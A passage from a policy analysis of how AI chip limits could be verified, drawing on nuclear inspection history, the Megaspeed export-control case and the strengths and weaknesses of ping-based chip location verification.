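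The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 helped persuade governments that they needed such a system, but they built it slowly. Inspectors started with research reactors and only later covered every declared facility in a country. States without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers offered to open their own civilian plants to inspectors, but not their weapons programmes. The IAEA has therefore never had to account for everything that matters inside the two strongest rivals, as an AI treaty would require.

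Nuclear inspections have worked well for declared facilities and badly for hidden ones, as the chip inspections in the treaty proposals would for chips. According to Baker, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from an inspected facility. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that routine inspections missed. Some of Iraq's were in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme, many states signed an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location. Inspectors still depend mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

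### How access ended

The United States and Russia agreed to stop New START inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia complained that sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine kept its inspectors from reaching American bases. American officials denied this, as the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the commission meant to settle such disputes.

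Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. It promised to stay within the treaty's limits but stopped sending data and notifications. The United States stopped sending its own data too, and that June the State Department (2023) announced that it would no longer facilitate Russian inspections on American territory. The United States wanted inspections to resume, but it would not give Russia access without getting access in return.

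New START expired on 5 February 2026 after 15 years in force, but inspectors had visited sites only during the first nine. President Trump chose not to extend the treaty and called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

American officials could still learn a good deal without inspections. In its report on 2024, the State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits. It could not rule out a small excess of warheads, because satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile. Inspections would have reduced that uncertainty, though the department acknowledges they would not have removed it.

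The IAEA's access to a country can break down, as it did in Iran in 2025. Military attacks damaged Iranian nuclear facilities that June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors, as its director general recalled in a speech republished by Energy Jobline (2025). Iran then passed a law that put conditions on further cooperation. The United States criticised the law in a September statement to the IAEA's board (*U.S. Statement*, 2025).

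The IAEA (2025) reported that by 19 November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but still lacked access to the damaged ones and to Iran's enriched uranium. Iran had not reported on its stockpile for more than five months, according to another *U.S. Statement* (2025). In July, the IAEA (2025) had reminded Iran that the agency aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month.

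A health emergency, a visa dispute, a war elsewhere or an attack on the inspected sites could each stop inspections under an AI treaty, even if no government had hidden a chip or admitted that it wanted to cheat.

### How far chips resemble missiles and uranium

Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, is cautiously optimistic about applying nuclear methods to AI. Baker argues that the main problems of checking large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already managed, if governments prepare. Governments would need secure ways to check hardware without exposing what it is computing, and to start a limited inspection system early so they could expand it quickly in a crisis.

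Random sampling keeps inspections manageable even though the world has tens of millions of AI chips, while New START covered hundreds of missiles. Baker considered a scenario with 2.5 billion chips and a violation that required 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting the violation. By Baker's rough estimate, the IAEA already examines about 140,000 items a year in its stocktaking alone.

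Size matters more. The guards at Votkinsk could ignore every vehicle too small to carry an SS-20, but a chip fits in a rucksack, so guards at a data centre would have to search people as well as lorries. Plutonium is just as easy to carry, but enough stolen plutonium for a bomb can sit in a cellar until somebody needs it, whereas ten thousand H100s are useful only while they are running, when they are much harder to hide.

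Uranium also leaves traces. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for particles, which is how the IAEA found signs of undeclared nuclear work at three sites in Iran. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. An inspector who reached a suspected data centre after its owner had removed the chips might find heavy power cables and cooling equipment, but those could have served ordinary computers.

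Inspectors have dealt with private owners before. A company, Hercules, owned the plant in Magna, and the IAEA inspects commercial power stations. The missiles that New START limited, however, belonged to two governments, which could order their own forces to cooperate. Most AI computing power belongs to companies that compete with one another and rent much of it to customers with secrets of their own. These companies would lose money whenever an inspection took chips out of service. Baker estimates that such interruptions would cost only 0.006% of world output, about three times the share that IAEA inspections cost, but warns that these calculations are extremely rough.

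Chips also age faster than anything nuclear inspectors count. A hidden stock loses value within years, and Baker suggests that owners could store old chips under watch until they were obsolete. But a limit on chips would need changing every year, because algorithms keep improving. The IAEA's figure of eight kilograms of plutonium does not, because that amount will make the same bomb in 2040 as today, though critics think the figure was always too high. NATO's offer of talks took eight years to produce the INF Treaty. A chip limit negotiated at that speed would be badly out of date before anyone signed it, unless the inspecting body could lower it without a new treaty.

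Chips compare best at the manufacturing stage. Baker notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is far more concentrated than that for uranium. But monitors at chip factories would be much busier than the Americans at Votkinsk, since Broadcom alone ships thousands of Google's chips a day. Nobody could inspect each chip as carefully as a missile, so Baker suggests counting the output with instruments on the production machines, with monitors at the gates as a backup.

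Baker is optimistic because the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures to detect violations, though very few states are known to have tested them. But New START's inspections failed in a way this record does not measure. One party stopped admitting inspectors, and the other could not make it readmit them.

In *The Aftermath*, published when New START expired, the Federation of American Scientists calls it "implausible" that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory without a major political shift. It adds that China, which has never accepted limits on its long-range nuclear weapons, broke off nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. The article is about missiles, but an AI treaty would need the consent of the same governments.

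As a substitute, the article proposes that governments agree to let one another count missile launchers and bombers by satellite, with no inspectors on the ground. This would help less with chips, because a satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show whether the chips are still in the racks.

There would also be less time to respond. Diplomats argued about New START inspections for at least six months before Russia suspended the treaty, and the missiles changed little in that time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a large cluster of chips could finish a banned training run in about a day.

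## Megaspeed: physical checks of AI chips in practice

American export-control officials already visit companies that buy AI chips, though no treaty inspector has yet counted chips in a data centre. One of the best-known cases is Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. It has reportedly acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, as part of purchases worth between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). By Barnett's figures, that many processors is enough for at least one frontier training run.

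US officials suspect that some of these chips went on to China, where American rules bar their sale. Megaspeed denies breaking the law. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the authorities had filed no charges in the case by early December 2026.

### How an end-use check works

In an end-use check, export-control officials visit a site to confirm that exported goods are in the right place and with the right party. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, can do this before a sale to see whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible use for the goods. After delivery, officials compare what they find at the site with the customer and destination in the sales paperwork. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers about a post-shipment review of this kind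 involving Megaspeed.

BIS agents have no power to enter a building in another country, so they need permission from both the host government and the company. The company has a reason to agree, because the US government can put a suspect buyer on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

At ten minutes each, checking all 136,000 of Megaspeed's chips would take five inspectors more than two years. Checking a random sample of 300 would take one inspector about 50 hours and would probably reveal whether 1% of all the chips were missing.

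The number of places to visit is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's estimates imply that countries other than the United States and China hold the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100s. At 5,000 chips per site, that would be 720 sites. Checking a sample of 300 chips at each site once a year would take 18 full-time staff, not counting travel, and quarterly checks would take 72. A government could afford 72 staff, but a smuggler could still remove all the chips from a site the day after a visit.

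*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares several ways of locating exported chips. It concludes that physical inspections and timed electronic signals are the two most feasible, ahead of video inspections and asking owners to send chips in. It favours electronic signals as the main method because they cost less and are easier to scale as the number of chips grows. Inspectors would then visit the sites where the signals suggested a problem.

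### From suspicion to a blacklisting

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a chronology of the Megaspeed case on 16 November. Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law-enforcement officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

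Singapore's police and customs had been running their own investigation into Megaspeed and several other companies since February 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). They suspected false declarations in purchases of servers that had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and wanted to know whether the servers had then been sent elsewhere. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence of any offence by Megaspeed's chief executive, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company.

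Megaspeed kept receiving chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, in November 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Nvidia says that the ban is still in force and that the Commerce Department has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. A delivery of that size is unlikely to have been spare parts. The chips may have come from server manufacturers, which buy processors from Nvidia and sell complete machines, or the buyer may have been an affiliate that the ban did not cover.

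On 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. They now need a licence for any item covered by US export rules, and officials will normally refuse one. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule does not state that any diversion took place.

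The US government could have acted sooner. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but that Commerce "has the pen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). The Senate Banking Committee wants to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

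### What the visits found

The official chronology describes one visit. A letter from the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) relays a *New York Times* report that US officials also found chips at a Malaysian data centre. Nvidia has described several checks of its own, most recently in chief executive Jensen Huang's Senate testimony on 3 December, summarised in The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026).

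| Who checked | When and where | What they reported | What they did not make public |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS agents with Singaporean officers | June 2025, at Megaspeed in Singapore | They made the visit and interviewed the chief executive | Notice given, number of chips seen, result |
| US officials | By October 2025, at a data centre in Malaysia | Export-controlled chips still in boxes (press report) | Number of chips, where they went next |
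| Nvidia | By June 2025 | Some equipment still in boxes, and resistance when it asked to examine certain units | Which units, how many, who refused |
| Nvidia | By mid-November 2025 | Inventory checks found everything where it should be | Number of chips checked, method |
| Nvidia | By December 2025, at further warehouses | The warehouses held the missing hardware | Number of chips found |

No published figure from these checks shows how many of Megaspeed's chips were in the right place. The inspectors may still have counted them. Investigators preparing a criminal case have good reasons to keep their evidence secret, and BIS may know far more than it has said. But without a published figure, other governments can't use these checks to prove where the chips were.

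The boxed equipment could be awaiting deployment, as Huang said, or resale. A company that buys chips before its data centre is ready has to store them, but boxed servers are also the easiest to resell because nobody has to take them out of service first. An inspector could distinguish the two cases by recording the serial numbers and returning a few months later to see whether the same machines were running.

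Accounts of the inspections also conflict. Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed because the company resisted inspection. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Both could be true if Megaspeed admitted government agents but turned away Nvidia's staff.

Nvidia's own explanations are harder to reconcile. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed, and that the answer was no. According to a person familiar with the call, Teter told a White House official around August 2026 that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity. According to Senator Cotton's letter, it was Megaspeed that stopped ordering, once Malaysia and Singapore began to crack down on smuggling. The halt also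 came a month after BIS asked for Nvidia's sales records, so Nvidia may have acted because of the investigation rather than anything its staff saw on a visit.

### The list matters more than the visit

The most serious known error in the Megaspeed case was in the records. Nvidia told US officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, but Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low. The omitted chips amount to more than a third of the 136,000 processors Megaspeed reportedly acquired. Inspectors relying on this count could have found every listed chip where it should be without learning that the other 50,000 existed.

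Indirect sales make this kind of mistake easy. Nvidia sells processors to server manufacturers, which sell machines to distributors or data-centre companies, and each firm knows only its own part of the chain. CSET's researchers recommend making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even if it changes hands several times. A chip registry under a treaty would record this information. Without one, officials had to reconstruct it from a supplier's records after they became suspicious.

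Journalists found some of the missing information without inspecting any sites. They learned of the November 2025 shipment from Malaysian import records. Nvidia had told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Bloomberg contacted all eight, and two said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this. The two replies don't prove that Nvidia's account was false, because an operator that rents out space may not know who owns its tenants' servers. Discrepancies like this are why inspectors should record the site, date and serial numbers of everything they check, so that someone else can repeat the work.

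A good list also has to stay current. Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant, so any chips in those buildings will have to move. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let inspectors watch that move.

### Identifying a chip, and how much warning to give

Even with a complete list, an inspector has to confirm that the machine in the rack is the one on the list. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* reports that some buyers copied the serial numbers of Nvidia-powered servers onto other servers, and that some smugglers changed the numbers recorded in the servers' operating systems. An inspector who doesn't trust the stickers therefore can't rely on the number in the operating system either.

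A reply signed with the chip's private key would be much harder to fake, but a chip cannot sign anything while it is in a box. To test one, inspectors would have to unpack a server, connect it to power and cooling, and start it up. In a warehouse of new equipment, they could test a small sample this way and seal the other boxes until their next visit.

The amount of warning matters because servers can be moved before an inspection. Neither the US government nor Nvidia has said how much notice Megaspeed received. BIS agents arrived in June 2025, about a month after their colleagues asked Nvidia for sales records and in the same month that Nvidia stopped sales. If Megaspeed learned of the request or the halt before the visit, it could have guessed that inspectors were coming. There is no public evidence that it moved any chips as a result. The draft treaty would grant the power to search vehicles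 leaving a site before it is opened for inspection, but nobody had that power in this case.

### Consent from two countries

Singapore's cooperation allowed American agents to visit a company on its territory and question its chief executive. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) places the June 2025 check in Singapore. But the servers that interested Singapore's police had gone to Malaysia, where Singapore could not authorise a data centre search. A visit to the company's offices could establish who ran it and what its records contained, but counting the chips required access in Malaysia.

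Many companies that rent out computing power have this structure, with an office in one country, data centres in a second and customers in a third. An inspection agreement with only the company's home government would miss much of its hardware. This is less of a problem for a treaty that makes each government responsible for every chip on its territory, whoever owns it. But the problem would remain if Malaysia, or any other country with large data centres, stayed outside the treaty.

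Megaspeed had a commercial reason to cooperate while it could still hope to buy more American chips. The Entity List decision has weakened that reason. It may also make the existing chips harder to track, because companies on the list struggle to get updates for equipment they already run, and adding location reporting to old chips might require one. Blacklisting Megaspeed limits its future purchases but doesn't show where its 136,000 processors are. It would be better to count a company's chips before blacklisting it, while the threat still gives it a reason to cooperate.

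### Whose inspectors?

This case involved three kinds of inspector, each with interests that could affect the result. Nvidia earned billions of dollars from Megaspeed's purchases, which Senator Cotton's letter puts at nearly 2% of a US supplier's worldwide data-centre sales in a year. A supplier knows its own equipment, but when it finds a problem it loses a customer and may face an investigation. Huang could not tell the Senate whether Nvidia had informed Commerce of its concerns in June 2025. He maintains that the company did not knowingly sell to firms that diverted chips (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

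The Senate Banking Committee published a letter from senators about another smuggling case. The senators argued that alleged diversion among Nvidia's partners in South-East Asia cast doubt on the company's monitoring in general. They wrote that if Nvidia could not detect chips leaving that region for China, it could hardly police the use of chips it shipped to China directly.

Government inspectors have no sales to protect, but they work for politicians who may want the matter dropped. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that Commerce stopped its investigation after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department. This explanation is more ordinary, since prosecutors often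 want other agencies to stand back from a criminal case, and it fits the official chronology. Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right, or whether both are.

The third inspector is an American law firm. Megaspeed announced on 12 November 2026 that it had hired the firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors and to independently verify its compliance with export controls. The lawyers would have access that nobody else has had, but Megaspeed is paying them, and it controls which buildings and records they see.

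The census could still be useful if the lawyers started with records from outside Megaspeed, combining Nvidia's sales, the server manufacturers' sales and customs data into one list. They could then look for every machine on the list and have its chips produce signed replies. They could also give the serial numbers to BIS, which could inspect a random sample itself. If they counted only the chips that Megaspeed showed them, the total would reveal little about missing chips. Even a perfect count could not show where each chip was in June 2025, unless BIS recorded serial numbers at the time.

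CSET's researchers worry about similar conflicts of interest in electronic tracking. They suggest that BIS certify an independent organisation to run the servers, so that neither the chip designers nor the owners control the results. A certified independent organisation could also carry out physical inspections, although a rival state would object to one that only the United States had certified.

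### How many chips reach China

The diversion of some AI chips is no longer in dispute. CSET's researchers call it "indisputable" but say the exact volume is unknown, and Huang told senators he believes smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. The evidence for the total amount diverted comes from court cases and from estimates of diversion that has not come to court.

The court cases are large compared with ordinary smuggling. Investigators seized more than $50 million in processors in an operation called Gatekeeper, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). The Justice Department says the network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth, GDN Online reported. That would be about 4,700 chips at the H100's original price of about $34,000. Prosecutors have charged 17 people across six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of "billions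 of dollars' worth" of semiconductors.

Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is probably much larger than that. That many H100s would have cost about $22 billion at their original price, though newer chips provide the same computing power for less. The gap could mean that the authorities catch only a small part of the smuggling, or that the estimate is too high.

An unnamed industry source gave fnnews (2026) a higher figure, saying that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips might have reached Chinese companies in one year through a loophole in the licensing rules. This single anonymous estimate is weak evidence, and buying chips through a loophole is different from smuggling them. But the difference would not matter to an inspector counting chips under a treaty, because every chip would have to appear in a register whether or not it was acquired legally.

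Bloomberg has also reported a rack of GB300 processors at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive. A company called Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte. Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". The report is evidence that banned chips are in China, but it does not establish that these chips came from Megaspeed.

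### How a treaty would differ

Megaspeed had never agreed to an inspection regime, so it did not have to declare every data centre, keep a register that foreign governments could examine or accept cameras between visits. Many of the problems in this case arose because those rules were absent, so treaty inspectors would not necessarily do as badly. With a complete register and regular visits, they would notice within a day that a third of the stock was missing.

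The journalists who checked Nvidia's claims uncovered Megaspeed's later imports using Malaysian trade data and interviews with landlords who were willing to answer questions. A government hiding chips from treaty inspectors could withhold such data and order landlords to stay silent.

Inspectors would also need to know who uses the chips, not just where they are. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Such chips would pass an end-use check that only confirmed their location.

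The inspections described publicly in this case took place in Singapore and Malaysia, where the chips were supposed to be. If some of the chips did go to China, confirming it in person would require China's consent. A treaty would have to include that consent in advance.

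## Locating a chip by timing its replies

An inspector's count of chips can be out of date within days. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, US Congressman Bill Foster describes a data centre in Singapore that passed an Nvidia inspection but was empty when Nvidia's staff returned a week or two later.

Ping-based location verification would let a checker test a chip's location every day without a visit. The checker would time the chip's signed replies to a server at a known place, called a landmark server. Computer scientists had already developed such methods to check where cloud companies keep customers' data. Brass and Aarne adapted them to AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and several later proposals build on their design.

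### From reply time to distance

The landmark server starts a clock when it sends the chip a challenge, which is a fresh random number, and stops it when the signed reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, so the time on the clock sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. For each millisecond of delay, the chip can therefore be at most 100 km away by fibre, or 150 km at the vacuum speed. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server, or 1,500 km if the signal might have taken a faster route than fibre.

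Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, buys chips that it is not allowed to send to China. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply in 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 km away by fibre and 1,200 km by any route. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre and 17 by any route. Ruling out other Chinese cities too requires a stricter limit. Sanya, on the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there could take as little as 20 milliseconds over fibre or 13 by any route.

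If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection. IAPS would treat this result as a reason to investigate, since it doesn't prove where the chip is.

IAPS works through a similar case using real delays between data centres and a landmark server in Osaka, though without any AI chips. Messages from Tokyo take 4.665 milliseconds one way, which would show that a chip there is within 933 km of Osaka and therefore not in China. Messages from Shanghai take 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, too wide to exclude much. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the delay is more than three times what the distance requires.

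If the test assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum rather than in fibre, the Tokyo chip's limit rises from 933 km to 1,400 km, just far enough to include Shanghai. An honest owner in Tokyo would then fail the test. When IAPS applied the vacuum speed to real delays, it estimated that honest chips might fail in more than half of cases. Assuming fibre speed avoids many of these failures, but someone with a faster link, such as a chain of radio or laser relays, could cheat. IAPS considers such a link possible but difficult, because converting the signal from fibre to radio and back takes time. Adding a server in Tokyo would solve the problem at either speed.

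### Combining several servers

One server can only place a chip inside a circle. A circle with an 800 km radius around Singapore covers most of the Malay Peninsula, much of Sumatra and part of Borneo. A second server adds a second circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap. If a server in Kuala Lumpur received a reply within 2 milliseconds, that alone would put the chip within 200 km of the city. One nearby server therefore often narrows the location more than several distant ones.

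The number of servers needed depends on what the checker wants to know. IAPS thinks a few dozen worldwide would be enough to show that chips are outside restricted countries. Western Europe or South America would need only several, while each major city in East Asia might need its own. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy everywhere.

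Researchers, working mostly with ordinary servers, have also tried to estimate where a machine is, which is harder than ruling places out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a method by Kohls and Diaz that adjusts a guessed position until it fits the distances from all the landmarks. Kohls and Diaz located machines in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, according to an unsigned outline that builds on the IAPS report and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*. In *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), Sheng, Sevani and colleagues reached similar accuracy over much of the area they tested, with a method designed to tolerate some dishonest landmarks.

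These estimates are tighter than the speed of light alone would allow because they use the internet's usual speed, which is much slower. In the outline's version, the landmarks first ping one another to measure the normal delay at each distance. A curve that covers about 95% of these measurements then converts a chip's delay into a maximum distance. The curve is wrong for about one honest measurement in twenty. More seriously, it is reliable only if the chip's owner has an ordinary internet connection, and a cheat could pay for a better one.

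### Why honest replies are slow

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path, because network companies send it through whichever partners they have contracts with. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km to cover 7,500 km. Some routes are far worse. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. At fibre speed, a 356-millisecond round trip gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the measurement doesn't rule out any location.

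Congestion adds further delay that varies from moment to moment, so the outline has each landmark send about 20 pings and use the fastest reply. Congestion can only slow a reply, so the fastest one gives the tightest valid limit on the chip's distance from the landmark. The outline also suggests comparing results over hours or days before accusing anyone, and putting landmarks in data centres that connect directly to the chip owners' internet providers.

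The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature. Each millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum distance at fibre speed. Most AI chips can't connect to the internet directly, so the server's ordinary processor has to relay the messages, which adds further delay. The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* assumes that signing takes less than a millisecond and suggests a way to separate signing time from network delay. The landmark pings an ordinary machine at the declared site, then the chip, and compares the two times. The difference should be small and steady if the chip is at the site, but will include the extra travel time if it is elsewhere.

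Subtracting a presumed signing time makes the result more precise but less secure. If the checker allows 5 milliseconds for signing and an owner finds a way to do it in 1, the 4 milliseconds saved let the owner move the chip 400 km without detection. Subtracting nothing gives a looser limit that no owner can evade.

### Adding delay, removing it and copying the key

An owner can easily slow a chip's reply by holding it back or sending it on a detour. This enlarges the circle around each landmark, but the chip is still inside it. Delay can make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be 5,000 km from Singapore, but not 500 km. It can't help an owner who has to prove that a chip is close to a landmark. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence", meaning that a quick reply shows that a machine is near, but a slow one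 doesn't show that it is far away.

For the same reason, forwarding messages doesn't work. A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to relay each challenge to the chip in Shenzhen. But the challenge would still have to travel to Shenzhen and the signature would have to travel back, so the reply would arrive too late.

Added delay works better against methods that estimate a position. An owner who slows the replies to some landmarks more than others can shift the best-fitting position in a chosen direction. IAPS cites earlier research on ordinary servers in which such attacks moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping notice. A checker who uses only maximum distances cannot be misled this way, because the overlap of the circles always contains the chip. However, added delay can make the overlap too large to be useful.

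Sources disagree about whether an owner can also make a chip look nearer. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), by the advocacy group American Security Fund and GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, calls this "physically impossible". IAPS warns that a private fibre line can do it by avoiding the detours and queues of the public internet. The two claims concern different kinds of check. A private line can beat a limit based on normal internet speeds, but not one based on the speed of light in fibre. If the checker in Singapore accepted replies within 40 milliseconds because replies from Shenzhen over the public internet usually take longer, a private line could let a chip in Shenzhen pass. With a limit of 17 milliseconds, no line would be fast enough.

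The method fails if someone copies the chip's private key, because an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur can then sign the challenge in time. A more precise clock at the landmark or additional landmarks would not prevent this.

ASF and GeoComply describe the key as "unextractable". Tee and Happel (2026) disagree in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, citing Nvidia's documentation as evidence that the company did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. James Petrie, a chip-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that the key is on the chip and very difficult to remove. According to the article, someone with highly specialised tools might still be able to remove it.

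Making keys "very difficult" to extract may be enough to deter smuggling. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to extract them one at a time and leave every chip working. In the case where chips worth $50 million resold for $103 million, the profit was about $36,000 per H100 at its original price, so extracting each key would have to cost less than that. A state breaking a treaty has no such limit on its spending, and IAPS puts treaty verification in its most demanding security category. Proposals for protecting keys against states rely on extra physical defences around the chip.

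### Why not use satellites?

Timing replies usually locates a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km, while a GPS receiver under an open sky can find its position to within about 3 metres. But satellite signals are faint and often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and the equipment inside interferes with them. A receiver and antenna would also take up space in or beside the chip, where manufacturers have little to spare.

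Even if GPS reception is good, the chip's owner controls the building and can transmit false signals inside it. Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, and IAPS cites researchers who built equipment to fake them for about $200. In another demonstration, a University of Texas team steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

Europe's Galileo satellites send signals that a receiver can authenticate. The outline suggests using them as a supplement at data centres near borders, where timing replies may not be precise enough. Owners would have to install antennas. Authentication would make signals harder to forge, but a satellite signal shows where the antenna is, so the checker would still need to know that the chip was close to it. IAPS warns that someone might record and replay even an encrypted signal. Ping-based verification times the chip's own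 reply, so leaving an antenna at the approved site would not help conceal that the chip had been moved.

### Tests on real chips

Three sources report that the method has worked on Nvidia's H100s. Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful but "rudimentary" prototype. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that a demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that rents computing by the second, as landmarks. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill of that name, refers to "working prototypes". None of the sources identifies who ran the tests or gives the number of chips, the distances or the errors.

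Nvidia has also privately demonstrated its own location software, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). TechInformed reports that the software times communication with servers that Nvidia runs. Published test measurements cover only part of the method.

| Tester | Chips | Landmarks | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | H100s, number unpublished | Google Cloud Run servers, number unpublished | Signed replies | Success, but no published distances or errors |
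| Nvidia | Unpublished | Nvidia's servers, number unpublished | Communication delay | Private demonstrations only |
| Alpay and Alpay | One B200 | 169 | Delay to the host computer | Within 44 km of the declared site; all 11 false sites rejected |
| Alpay and Alpay | One V100 | 167 | Delay to the host computer | Within 270 km; all 11 false sites rejected |
| Tee and Happel | 24 H200s | None | Identity only | 98.8% correct with one run, 100% with two |

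Alpay and Alpay rented their chips from cloud companies and used RIPE Atlas, a public network of internet measurement devices, as landmarks. The B200 and the V100 had almost the same number of landmarks, but the nearest landmark gave a limit of 79 km for the B200 and 298 km for the V100. An earlier test on a server in Sofia used 30 landmarks, but the tightest limit was 3,168 km, which was too loose to distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik. These results support putting landmarks close to the chips.

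One of the 169 devices in the B200 test reported a delay that was physically impossible for its registered location, probably because its owner had registered the wrong place. Alpay and Alpay discarded the device because it disagreed with the others, but a checker with only a few landmarks might not notice such an error. ASF and GeoComply propose that landmarks regularly time one another to confirm their own positions.

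The main weakness of these tests is that no chip signed the replies. The landmarks timed the path to the computer that housed the chip, and Alpay and Alpay identified the chip separately by measuring tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach its memory. The timed messages did not carry this fingerprint, so although Alpay and Alpay argue that it would expose a substitute, a computer at the declared site could answer the messages quickly while a distant chip supplied the fingerprint more slowly. They recommend the method for cooperative hosts and say that it isn't tamper-proof.

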